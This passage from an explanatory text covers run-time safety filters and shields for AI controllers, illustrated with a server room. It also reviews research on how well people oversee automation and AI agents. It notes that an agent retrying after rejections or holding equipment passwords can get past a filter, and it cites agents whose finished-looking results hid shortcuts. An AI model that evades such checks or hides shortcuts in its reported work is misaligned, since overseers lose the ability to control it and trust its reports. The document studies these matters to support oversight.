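At 27 °C the command passes, because the next reading will be at most 28 °C and the fallback still works from there. At 27.5 °C the monitor rejects it, the fallback takes over, and the room peaks at 29.5 °C. The monitor should return control only at a clearly lower temperature, such as 25 °C, or the two controllers will keep replacing each other.

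The controller under supervision can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, quickly noticed the dive and radioed three times for the student to recover, but could not control the student's aircraft. An automatic system, which the jets had carried for less than two years, then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

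Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted component checks a complex controller during operation. Hobbs and colleagues consider it a great advantage that the check does not depend on how the main controller works. This means engineers can retrain or replace the agent without repeating the safety analysis. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. If the fallback takes over every hour, it may keep the room safe, but there is little reason to have an agent.

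### Control barrier functions

Switching to the fallback replaces the agent's whole command, even if a small change would have been enough. A safety filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the agent requested. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance Control Policies*, write this as

u_act = the u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖, subject to the safety conditions,

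where u_des is the requested command and u_act is the one that reaches the equipment.

A control barrier function supplies the safety condition. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and for every safe state there must be some available command that keeps h from falling too fast. For a 30 °C limit, a natural choice is the remaining margin, h = 30 − T. If the filter lets the room use at most half of that margin in each step, the condition is

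h(t+1) ≥ 0.5·h(t).

In another room, each command takes effect within one step. The thermometer reads 28 °C, and disturbances such as a change in workload add at most 0.2 °C per step. To save energy, the agent requests a fan speed that would let the room warm by 1.5 °C. The margin is 2 °C, so the room may warm by at most 1 °C in this step. The filter reserves 0.2 °C of that for disturbances and permits a planned rise of 0.8 °C.

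The next table follows the room if the agent keeps asking for more warmth and the disturbance is always at its worst.

| Step | Temperature | Margin | Half the margin | Planned change the filter permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.00 °C | 2.00 | 1.00 | rise of 0.80 |
| 1 | 29.00 °C | 1.00 | 0.50 | rise of 0.30 |
| 2 | 29.50 °C | 0.50 | 0.25 | rise of 0.05 |
| 3 | 29.75 °C | 0.25 | 0.125 | fall of at least 0.075 |
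| 4 | 29.875 °C | 0.125 | 0.063 | fall of at least 0.138 |

The temperature approaches 30 °C but never crosses it. From step 3 on, the filter has to override the agent and cool the room, because the disturbance alone would use more than half the margin. h is a valid control barrier function for this room only if the fans can provide 0.2 °C of cooling per step at the limit.

The original request would have taken the room to only 29.7 °C, so a plain limit of 30 °C would have allowed it. The stricter filter helps when the model is somewhat wrong. If the room warms twice as much as predicted, the full request ends at 31.2 °C and the filtered one at 29.8 °C. A fraction smaller than one half would give more protection, but the agent would save less energy.

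The calculation is fast enough for most equipment. Dunlap and colleagues tested filters with six safety conditions for a spacecraft inspecting another spacecraft, using four processors of kinds used in space. A neural network and the fastest type of filter together took less than 20 milliseconds per command. Filters that work in discrete steps, like the one in the table, often need a slower solver when the system is more complicated than a single temperature.

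### What a proof of safety assumes

The proof that the room stays below 30 °C depends on four assumptions. The table shows what can happen when each of them fails.

| Assumption | How it can fail | True temperature |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | The room warms three times as much as planned | 28 + 2.4 + 0.2 = 30.6 °C |
| Disturbances are bounded | An open door adds 1.5 °C instead of 0.2 | 28 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 30.3 °C |
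| Measurement is adequate | The sensor reads 1.5 °C too low | 29.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 30.5 °C |
| The fallback works from the current state | At 29.75 °C, clogged fans can stop the planned rise but can't cool the room | 29.75 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 30.15 °C after two steps |

The faulty sensor is the hardest failure to notice. The thermometer reads 28 °C when the room is at 29.5 °C, so the filter permits the same 0.8 °C as before. The room can then reach 30.5 °C while the log shows 29 °C and no violation. If the agent keeps requesting heat, the reading approaches 30 °C while the true temperature approaches 31.5 °C.

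A designer who knows the sensor can be wrong by up to 1.5 °C can subtract that error from the margin. At a reading of 28 °C, this leaves a margin of 0.5 °C, and the filter allows a rise of only 0.05 °C. This keeps the room safe but gives the agent little freedom to act, so a more accurate sensor may help more than a better filter.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved that cleverer software cannot avoid this trade-off. Suppose two states of the system require different safe decisions. Let δ measure how well the available data distinguish them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Let α be the chance that the filter permits something unsafe, and β the chance that it refuses something it should have allowed. Then

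α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If rooms at 28 °C and 29.5 °C produce identical readings, δ is 0. A filter that permits unsafe warming at most 5 percent of the time must then refuse safe warming at least 95 percent of the time.

Wan and colleagues also point out that an agent that tries again after each rejection is more likely to get an unsafe command accepted. Suppose a statistical test wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe commands. If an agent submits ten different unsafe commands and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With 50 attempts, it is about 92 percent. A language model that proposes something new after each refusal has the same effect, even if it isn't malicious.

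The remedy is to work out the whole set of safe commands before the agent proposes anything, and to limit the chance that this set contains any unsafe command. The temperature filter's set is already fixed in advance, because it permits every planned rise up to 0.8 °C and no others. If the filter's measurements and model are right, the agent gains nothing by retrying. The guarantee also requires that the agent have no other way to control the equipment. For instance, an agent with the password to the fan unit's settings could change the limit.

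Small risks add up over many steps. Wan and colleagues bound the chance of a violation by the sum of the risks at each step, plus any risk left over from the original safety analysis. If the risk is one in 10,000 per step, the 288 steps in a day contribute up to 2.9 percent, which is far too much for a room that should run for years.

### Predictive safety filters

The temperature filter checks only one step ahead. A predictive safety filter uses a model to plan several steps:

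1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The filter searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the proposal and keeps every predicted state within the limits. The sequence must end in a state from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
3. The filter sends only the first command, takes a new measurement and plans again.

A filter of this kind could stop the agent from warming the room if a large computing job is due to start in half an hour. It needs a good model, which engineers often don't have. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses several neural networks to learn the system's behaviour from data. The filter treats predictions as unreliable where the networks disagree, and avoids plans that would lead to those conditions.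 The method starts from a controller that is already safe in a small region, and the permitted region grows as data arrive.

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated pendulum, a pole balancing on a cart, and a drone. It led to fewer violations during training than an earlier filter based on neural networks, and the agents performed about as well as agents without a filter. The improvement was larger for the cart and the drone. However, to make the method practical, the researchers simplified the calculation of how errors spread, which breaks the formal guarantee. The proof applies to a stricter version that they did not run in the training experiments.

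A filter can also keep a system safe while preventing it from completing its task. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026), a simulated car had to reach one of four parking spaces among stationary obstacles. The learned policy proposed four routes and weighted each, and a conventional filter tried to follow the route with the highest weight. In 50 scenarios where a wall blocked the favoured side, the car stopped safely near the wall and never reached a space.

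Jun and Joa's filter considers all four routes at once and can move to a less favoured one if it is feasible. It reached a parking space in 98 of 100 scenarios when it planned one second ahead and in 99 when it planned two seconds ahead, with no collisions. With no wall in the way, the conventional filter succeeded in all 50 scenarios when it planned two seconds ahead but stalled when it planned only one. An operator who counted only collisions would rate both filters as perfect. But cars that stop safely can still disrupt a city, as a fleet of them did during the San Francisco blackout, so a test should also measure how often the system finishes its task.

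*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that learns by trial and reward, without an explicit model. Engineers can formally check its mathematical structure, and in benchmark tasks it intervened less than the filters its designers compared it with. The safety certificate doesn't yet cover uncertainty about the system, such as that caused by an open door or a clogged fan.

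### Shielding and filters that adjust themselves

Shielding applies run-time assurance to an agent that learns by trial and reward. The shield blocks unsafe actions while the agent is learning, when it is most likely to try something dangerous. If a crop agent has ten possible actions and three would flood the field, the shield lets it choose only among the other seven. The agent might never learn to avoid those three itself, so an operator should test it again before removing the shield after training.

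A shield or filter that is itself a learned model will make mistakes, especially in conditions its training data did not cover. Adaptive conformal methods measure those mistakes during operation and adjust how cautious the filter is. In Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, the filter estimates how safe each proposed action is, later compares that estimate with an updated one based on the next observation, and records how much it overestimated safety.

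Suppose the filter estimates that an action will leave a margin of 1 °C, but 10 percent of its past estimates were at least 0.6 °C too high. It then counts on only 0.4 °C. If the operator requires 0.5 °C, the filter switches to the safest policy it has learned. After each step it updates its allowed error rate:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ·(α − err(t)).

Here α is the operator's target, err(t) is 1 if the last estimate fell outside its allowance and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast the allowed rate adjusts. With a target of 10 percent and λ = 0.05, each error lowers the allowed rate by 4.5 percentage points and each correct estimate raises it by 0.5, so a few errors in a row make the filter much more cautious.

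The long-run error rate approaches the target even if conditions change. With these settings and a starting value of 10 percent, the rate is at most 16.6 percent after one day of five-minute steps and 10.9 percent after a week. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits how often the filter misjudges its own safety estimate, but all the errors could fall on the hottest afternoon of the week. The guarantee also doesn't prove that the backup policy is safe.

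In two simulated driving tasks, the adaptive filter had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The adaptive filter is a sensible way to decide when to stop trusting an agent, but a system that can do irreversible damage still needs a fixed limit as a backup.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's switch from advice to direct control of its cooling, which it announced in 2018, combined many of these ideas. Operators had found that carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safety mechanisms:

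| Mechanism | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the AI has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against the site's own limits |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety constraints |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud system in contact with the equipment |
| Automatic failover | Moves to a neutral state if the AI violates a constraint |
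| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Backup rules | Run the cooling when the AI is not in control |
| Human override | Lets operators take over at any time |

The last six rows amount to a Simplex design with a person added. The second check at the site is particularly valuable because it still works if the cloud software is faulty. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings as a result.

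When direct control began, the system used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. Nine months later the reduction was about 30 percent, an increase Google attributed to more data. These figures cover only cooling, so the percentage saving for a whole data centre would be smaller. Google had reported a 40 percent cut in cooling energy in 2016, when the AI only gave advice. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected that other researchers could not reproduce that result.

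Gamble and Gao wrote that the system was operating "safely and dependably", but they didn't report how many failovers, overrides or constraint violations occurred, so it is unclear whether the eight mechanisms were almost never needed or prevented an accident every week. A 30 percent saving would be consistent with either. It would have been especially useful to know how often the site's own check rejected an action that the cloud had approved, since that would show how much the second layer contributed.

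### Cooling systems since 2018

Later field trials have been smaller, but researchers have disclosed more about their methods. In 2022, researchers working with Trane Technologies, a building-management company, reported live trials of reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts this as two live experiments rather than a lasting deployment. It does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Google's public account describes predictions and a search for the best action. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 deployment in a working data centre, where a controller trained on past records saved 14 to 21 percent.

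Filters that correct an agent's unsafe actions before they take effect appear to work better than penalties. If a designer only subtracts points during training whenever a data center overheats, the agent may accept some overheating in exchange for lower energy use. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that first learned from an existing controller and then had its actions filtered this way. It had far fewer temperature violations than with penalties and still saved substantial power. However, according to the review, evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

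*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) combines two safeguards. A filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and a policy reaches the real equipment only after it has performed well in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the particular data centre. If the filter and the twin use the same model of the room, however, they share its errors, and a single error can let an unsafe policy pass both checks.

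*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a slower rollout for agents that control liquid cooling. Engineers first develop the policy and its limits in simulation, then test them with real control hardware. In shadow mode, the next stage, the agent receives live data and logs its decisions while the existing system stays in control. The agent then gets supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the plant. Shadow mode has the same weakness as a silent trial in a hospital, because the agent's decisions do not affect the readings it receives. In a real building, they do so only in the last stage.

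### Rules for language-model forecasts

An agent that runs on a language model needs an earlier check, because its output may not be a usable forecast. *TemporalBench* (Weng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,775 tasks from retail, healthcare, energy and physical experiments to four agent systems and to a language model working alone. In the runs that used GPT-4o, a large share of the errors were failures to control the output. The most common failure of the general-purpose agents was a forecast of the wrong length, which accounted for more than 40 percent of errors in AgentScope and nearly two thirds in MetaGPT. Other outputs broke the required format or contained wildly implausible numbers.

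Without added context, 89 to 96 percent of forecasts succeeded on hospital data, but only 5 to 34 percent did on electricity data. The electricity forecasts were probably harder to complete because they were longer. A published electricity example requires 168 values, while a hospital example requires 29.

Models newer than GPT-4o have the same problem. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from mid-2026 on 10,000 forecasts of 30 to 900 values. Both almost always produced the right number of values in short forecasts.

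| | Right length, medium forecasts | Right length, long forecasts | Stayed within the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.9% | 40.5% | 97.4% |
| MoiraiAgent | 100% | 100% | 99.98% |

MoiraiAgent uses GPT-5.6 Sol too, but a separate forecasting model first produces a series of the right length, which the language model then edits by writing code. This design solved a problem that a stronger language model had only reduced. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by restricting the language model to choosing among forecasts from a numerical model. This prevents the language model from inventing numbers, but also from choosing an outcome that the numerical model didn't propose.

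Weng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is disciplined output rather than reasoning about time. Their error analysis doesn't fully support this, because it covers only invalid answers, broken formats, wrong lengths and extreme numbers, which leaves out a forecast that is wrong by 3 °C. The agents' reasoning was also poor, with only 3 to 14 percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions that required relating retail data to its context.

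The distinction matters for oversight because simple rules catch only some of these errors. In the server room, a rule could require exactly twelve temperatures for the next hour, all between 10 and 45 °C.

| Error in the forecast | Does the rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| Eleven values instead of twelve | Yes, by length |
| A sentence where a number should be | Yes, by format |
| 75, because the agent used Fahrenheit | Yes, by range |
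| Eleven values, with the last one repeated to make twelve | No |
| Yesterday's readings used as today's | No |
| 24 °C when the room is heading for 27 °C | No |

The software should reject a forecast of the wrong length instead of repairing it. Liu and colleagues cut long forecasts and padded short ones, which is reasonable for scoring. In a control loop, these repairs could hide a fault. If the agent left out the third value, every later value would be five minutes early, and padding the end would make the forecast look complete.

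Errors that pass these checks are common. *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a test on changing data, found that agents read the wrong rows or timestamps and calculated over the wrong time windows. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) lists errors in which agents misread statistics or gave a different answer from the correct one their code had produced. A rule that compares the final answer with the program's output could catch that last error, but a generic range check would not.

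Rules can use more context to catch some plausible errors. For example, a rule can reject data with old timestamps, or compare the forecast with one from a simple statistical model and send large differences to a person. Rules can also limit what the agent can do with a bad forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that broad permissions to use tools can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order or alert. An agent that can change the target temperature by at most 1 °C will do less damage with a wrong forecast than one that controls the fans, the scheduler and the chilled water. But if the agent wrongly forecasts 24 °C and the simple model agrees, the comparison will miss the error, and the fans will slow down until the thermometer shows the mistake or a technician notices it.

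## How often do people catch an automated system's errors?

A technician may notice heat in the server room that both forecasting models missed, but the chance depends on whether the technician is watching a screen, taking over in a hurry, correcting a forecast or reviewing finished work. Even within one recent study, people reviewing an AI agent's code fixed from 8 to 75 percent of the hidden errors, depending on the task. Most of the older evidence comes from conventional automation such as autopilots and plant controls.

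### Watching for rare faults

Companies usually automate a process because a computer controls it better than a person, and then they ask a person to check the computer. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, called this an impossible task. When a computer weighs more factors and works faster than the operator, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge also concluded from vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. This claim is a little too strong, because people in those experiments detected less over time but did not stop detecting altogether. The decline still matters because a technician's shift lasts much longer than half an hour.

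An alarm can monitor the system, but someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

People who do notice a fault may be poorly prepared to deal with it. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to learn what the process was doing, but someone who takes over suddenly can't do this. Manual skill also fades without practice, particularly the sense of how strongly to act and when. Bainbridge warned that an out-of-practice operator can make a process oscillate, as the fan controller did when its gain was too high.

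Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how an automated system's reliability affects how well people monitor it. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the variable-reliability group.

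When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from dividing attention between tasks, so a technician who also answers the phone and orders spare parts is at more risk of complacency than one who only watches the room. The sessions were too short to show how a dedicated watcher performs after several hours.

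More automation also tends to make failures harder for people to handle. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned, but they performed worse and knew less about the situation when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation had a rank correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a failure, on a scale from −1 to 1.

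The penalty was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Google's cooling system was already choosing actions in 2016, when it recommended them to operators, who then carried them out. Having operators carry out the actions may therefore do little to keep them aware of the situation.

Few of the 18 studies tested professionals in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that laboratory data can predict performance in complex systems, published a study in 2019 that tested crews in a simulated nuclear control room. A computerised system guided the crews through procedures with varying degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling faults, and one measure of their awareness improved.

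Wickens and colleagues reply that the faults were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, while the support system kept working, so the result doesn't show what happens when the automation itself gives a wrong instruction. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop with more automation. These are good objections, but they leave the size of the effect in real control rooms unknown.

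Small samples limit newer experiments too. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, split into four groups of 23. One group had AI decision support. Even if all 23 members of a group handled a given fault correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

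### Taking over within seconds

Automated driving provides the most data on how fast people can take control. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume driving at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. At that speed, the slowest driver's car would travel about 800 metres before the driver had control. A designer who plans for the average driver will leave many slower drivers too little time.

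In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments on takeover time, which is how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or another device. They also responded faster if they had already taken over once in the experiment. How often drivers look away in ordinary use is less clear. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies recording many more glances away from the road when the automation was on.

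Takeover time is usually measured until the driver steers or brakes, which a person can do before understanding the problem. The Boeing 737 MAX is a tragic example of the difference between reacting to a problem and understanding it. Its flight-control software, MCAS, was conventional automation with no learned model. It relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. When a pilot corrected the movement, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed again if the sensor reading was still high.

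Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and counter it, and that if it continued, they would follow an existing procedure to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure behind the movement. In a real failure, pilots also faced a shaking control column and warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A congressional investigation later reported that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

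Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. On the first flight, operated by Lion Air, the captain countered software that was pushing the nose down more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer. The crew noticed the symptom immediately, and each correction worked for a few seconds, but they never identified the cause. On the second, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, the crew cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust it by hand. People can run out of time to prevent harm while detecting an error, deciding how to respond or carrying out the response.

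A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before with the same fault. They cut the power to the motor and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit. Some crews could therefore respond as Boeing had assumed, but Boeing had counted on every crew doing so.

The redesigned software compares two sensors and acts only once for each detected event. It can no longer command more movement than pilots can overcome with the control column. These hard rules do not depend on how quickly a pilot works out what is wrong.

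### Correcting a forecast

Planners have more time than pilots to check an automated system's output, and they have a better record of catching its errors. A 2009 study by Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust forecasts produced by software. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies.

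| Type of adjustment | Usual effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large | Tended to improve it more |
| Small | Often reduced it |
| Downward | Improved it more often |
| Upward | Improved it much less often, and more often went in the wrong direction |

Planners usually need a reason, such as a cancelled promotion, to make a large change, while a small change may be a reaction to noise. Suppose a forecast of 100 units has a typical error of 10, so its average squared error is 100. A planner who moves it up or down by 5 with no new information raises the average squared error to 100 + 25 = 125. If the planner knows about a promotion that will sell 50 extra units and adds only 40, the change still greatly improves the forecast. The poor results of upward changes suggest optimism, since people in a company tend to hope for more sales.

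Later field studies are less favourable to planners. Naghmeh Khosrowabadi and colleagues (2022) studied adjustments to AI-generated forecasts at a large grocery retailer and found that they did not improve accuracy on average. Large upward adjustments were common and usually inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and generally more accurate. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) found that letting merchants override a data-driven tool reduced profits by almost 6 percent. The overrides helped with products in the growth stage but hurt with mature and declining ones. A new product has little sales history, so a merchant is more likely to know something that is missing from the tool's data.

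A company could therefore refuse small adjustments, require a reason for upward ones and score each planner's changes against the original forecast. These scores can be misleading if the company acts on the forecast, because its sales log may not show the sales it missed, as happened at the bakery.

### Deciding together

Adding a person to an AI system often gives worse decisions than letting the better of the two decide alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found this in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The losses were in tasks where people choose between options, and there were gains in tasks where they create something.

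Two of the experiments show how much depends on who is better at the start.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who outperformed the AI seem to have been better at knowing when to trust it. In the hotel task, people sometimes replaced the AI's correct answer with their own wrong one.

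Human review can also increase the error rate of a good agent. Suppose a reviewer catches 39 percent of an agent's errors but wrongly changes 1 percent of its correct decisions. If the agent is wrong 10 percent of the time, review reduces the error rate to about 7 percent. If the agent is wrong only 1 percent of the time, review raises the error rate to 1.6 percent. Review adds more errors than it removes once the agent's error rate falls below 2.5 percent, so a reviewer who used to reduce errors can increase them after the agent improves.

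These experiments predate current AI systems, which are better than people at many more tasks, so cases like the hotel one are probably more common now. But a reviewer who lowers average accuracy by introducing several minor mistakes may still be worth having if they also stop one disastrous order. The meta-analysis doesn't measure this benefit.

### Reviewing an AI agent's work

Agents hand over work that looks complete, so a reviewer has to decide how closely to check it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people do this. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a built-in test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions explained that the test covered only basic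 functions.

In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results (39 percent). Nearly all participants checked something beyond the required test, but many did not check the right thing.

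| Stage reached | Number of the 71 defects |
|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Understood the evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect this way | 26 |

The other two fixes came from general checks or from reading the code. In five cases, participants had the evidence but did not see what it meant.

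In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers left a hidden defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of hidden defects fixed rose with programming skill, from 17 percent among beginners to 39 percent among intermediate programmers and 57 percent among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

These rates can change whether a review is worth its cost. In the earlier example of the chain of shops, the reviewer caught 60 percent of wrong orders, and each review saved $60 and cost $25. At 39 percent, a review would save $39 and still be worthwhile, but at the beginners' 17 percent it would save $17, which is less than it costs.

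Experienced professionals also take shortcuts. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 developers described how they supervise coding agents. They set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. But some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, an assumption that failed in the experiment. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the interviews show that these habits exist but don't establish how common they are.

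Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74 percent depended mainly on human evaluation and 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. Soft warnings are also easy to dismiss without much thought, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022.

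Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper cites studies of critical thinking and skill loss but includes no experiment of its own. In the coding study, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects than those who rarely did, but a single session cannot rule out a decline over several years. Bainbridge had already raised the same concern about plant operators.

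### From code to live control

A coding experiment differs from a control room in ways that could raise or lower the share of errors people catch.

| | Coding experiment | Server room | Likely effect on detection in the server room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of errors | Four of six tasks | Perhaps one command in 1,000 | Lower |
| Time available | No fixed limit in the task | 20 minutes until permanent damage | Lower |
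| Can the reviewer repeat a test? | Yes, as often as needed | Not under the same conditions | Lower |
| Feedback | None for hidden defects | A new temperature every five minutes | Higher |
| Familiarity | A new problem each time | The same room every day | Higher |

The time people need to find an error could matter most. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. In the server room, eleven minutes would use up more than half the time before harm occurs, and the fans would not yet have begun to respond. But people can spot many control errors just by reading a thermometer, whereas the missing refund would stay hidden until a customer complained.

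The 39 percent figure should therefore not go into a safety calculation for a building. The way people failed is more likely to apply to buildings than the rate is. A technician can easily check that the fans are running and the temperature reading is normal, feel confident, and never check whether the thermometer is right.

Errors are also harder to catch when an agent acts through many connected tools, because a reviewer may not be able to see what it did. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Some results looked finished until a closer review found a shortcut or misaligned data behind them. They conclude that people can intervene in time only if they know the system's limits, can observe its actions and have real control over it.

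### Context missing from the data

Reviewers also contribute knowledge that no automated check has. A technician may know that builders are about to open a wall, just as the shop manager knew about the street festival. In the coding study, one participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters. The participant ran that test, which no rule required, and found the defect.

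*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat variation in human behaviour as a fault to remove, even though many of their own solutions depend on it. Written procedures, for example, cannot cover every situation, so designers expect operators to fill the gaps, as a crew did the day before the first 737 MAX crash. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

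This is a strong argument for letting people add information, but it doesn't show that they should always set the final number. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a classroom experiment that separates these two roles. In one version, students see an algorithm's recommended order and choose the final quantity. In another, a language model also advises them. In a third, the student writes guidance for the language model, which then sets the order. A manager could use the third arrangement to report the festival without also making small, harmful changes to forecasts that were already good. The language model could still misread the guidance, so the order would need a hard limit.

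### Remedies and their evidence

Varying an automated system's reliability helped people catch its failures in the 1993 experiment. Copying this directly would be unwise because it would mean making a real system, such as a cooling system, perform worse every ten minutes. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures destroy the operator's trust. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

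A better option is to give the work back to people regularly. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. A 1996 follow-up to the complacency experiment supports this, since people detected more of the automation's later failures after doing the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes. In the server room, a technician could set the fans for ten minutes a day while the hard rules stayed on.

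Several kinds of study support training. Drivers took over faster if they had already done so once. In the coding study, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before and were about as confident, but they recognised more of the defects. Some of the improvement may have come from suspicion rather than skill, because one participant said the results suggested "a trap in the questions".

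The suspicion that follows a failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the result holds, a yearly course would do little to keep people alert, although it could still teach them what to check. Simulators are also limited because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses.

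The evidence that displays help is weaker than the enthusiasm for them. A presentation on a NASA site argues that transparent displays can reduce the problems people have when automation fails, while keeping the benefits of automation. That is plausible for a display that shows the operator something new, such as how much fan capacity remains. But in the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. A display also has to work, and on most 737 MAX aircraft, an alert that the two nose-angle sensors disagreed was inactive because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional indicator.

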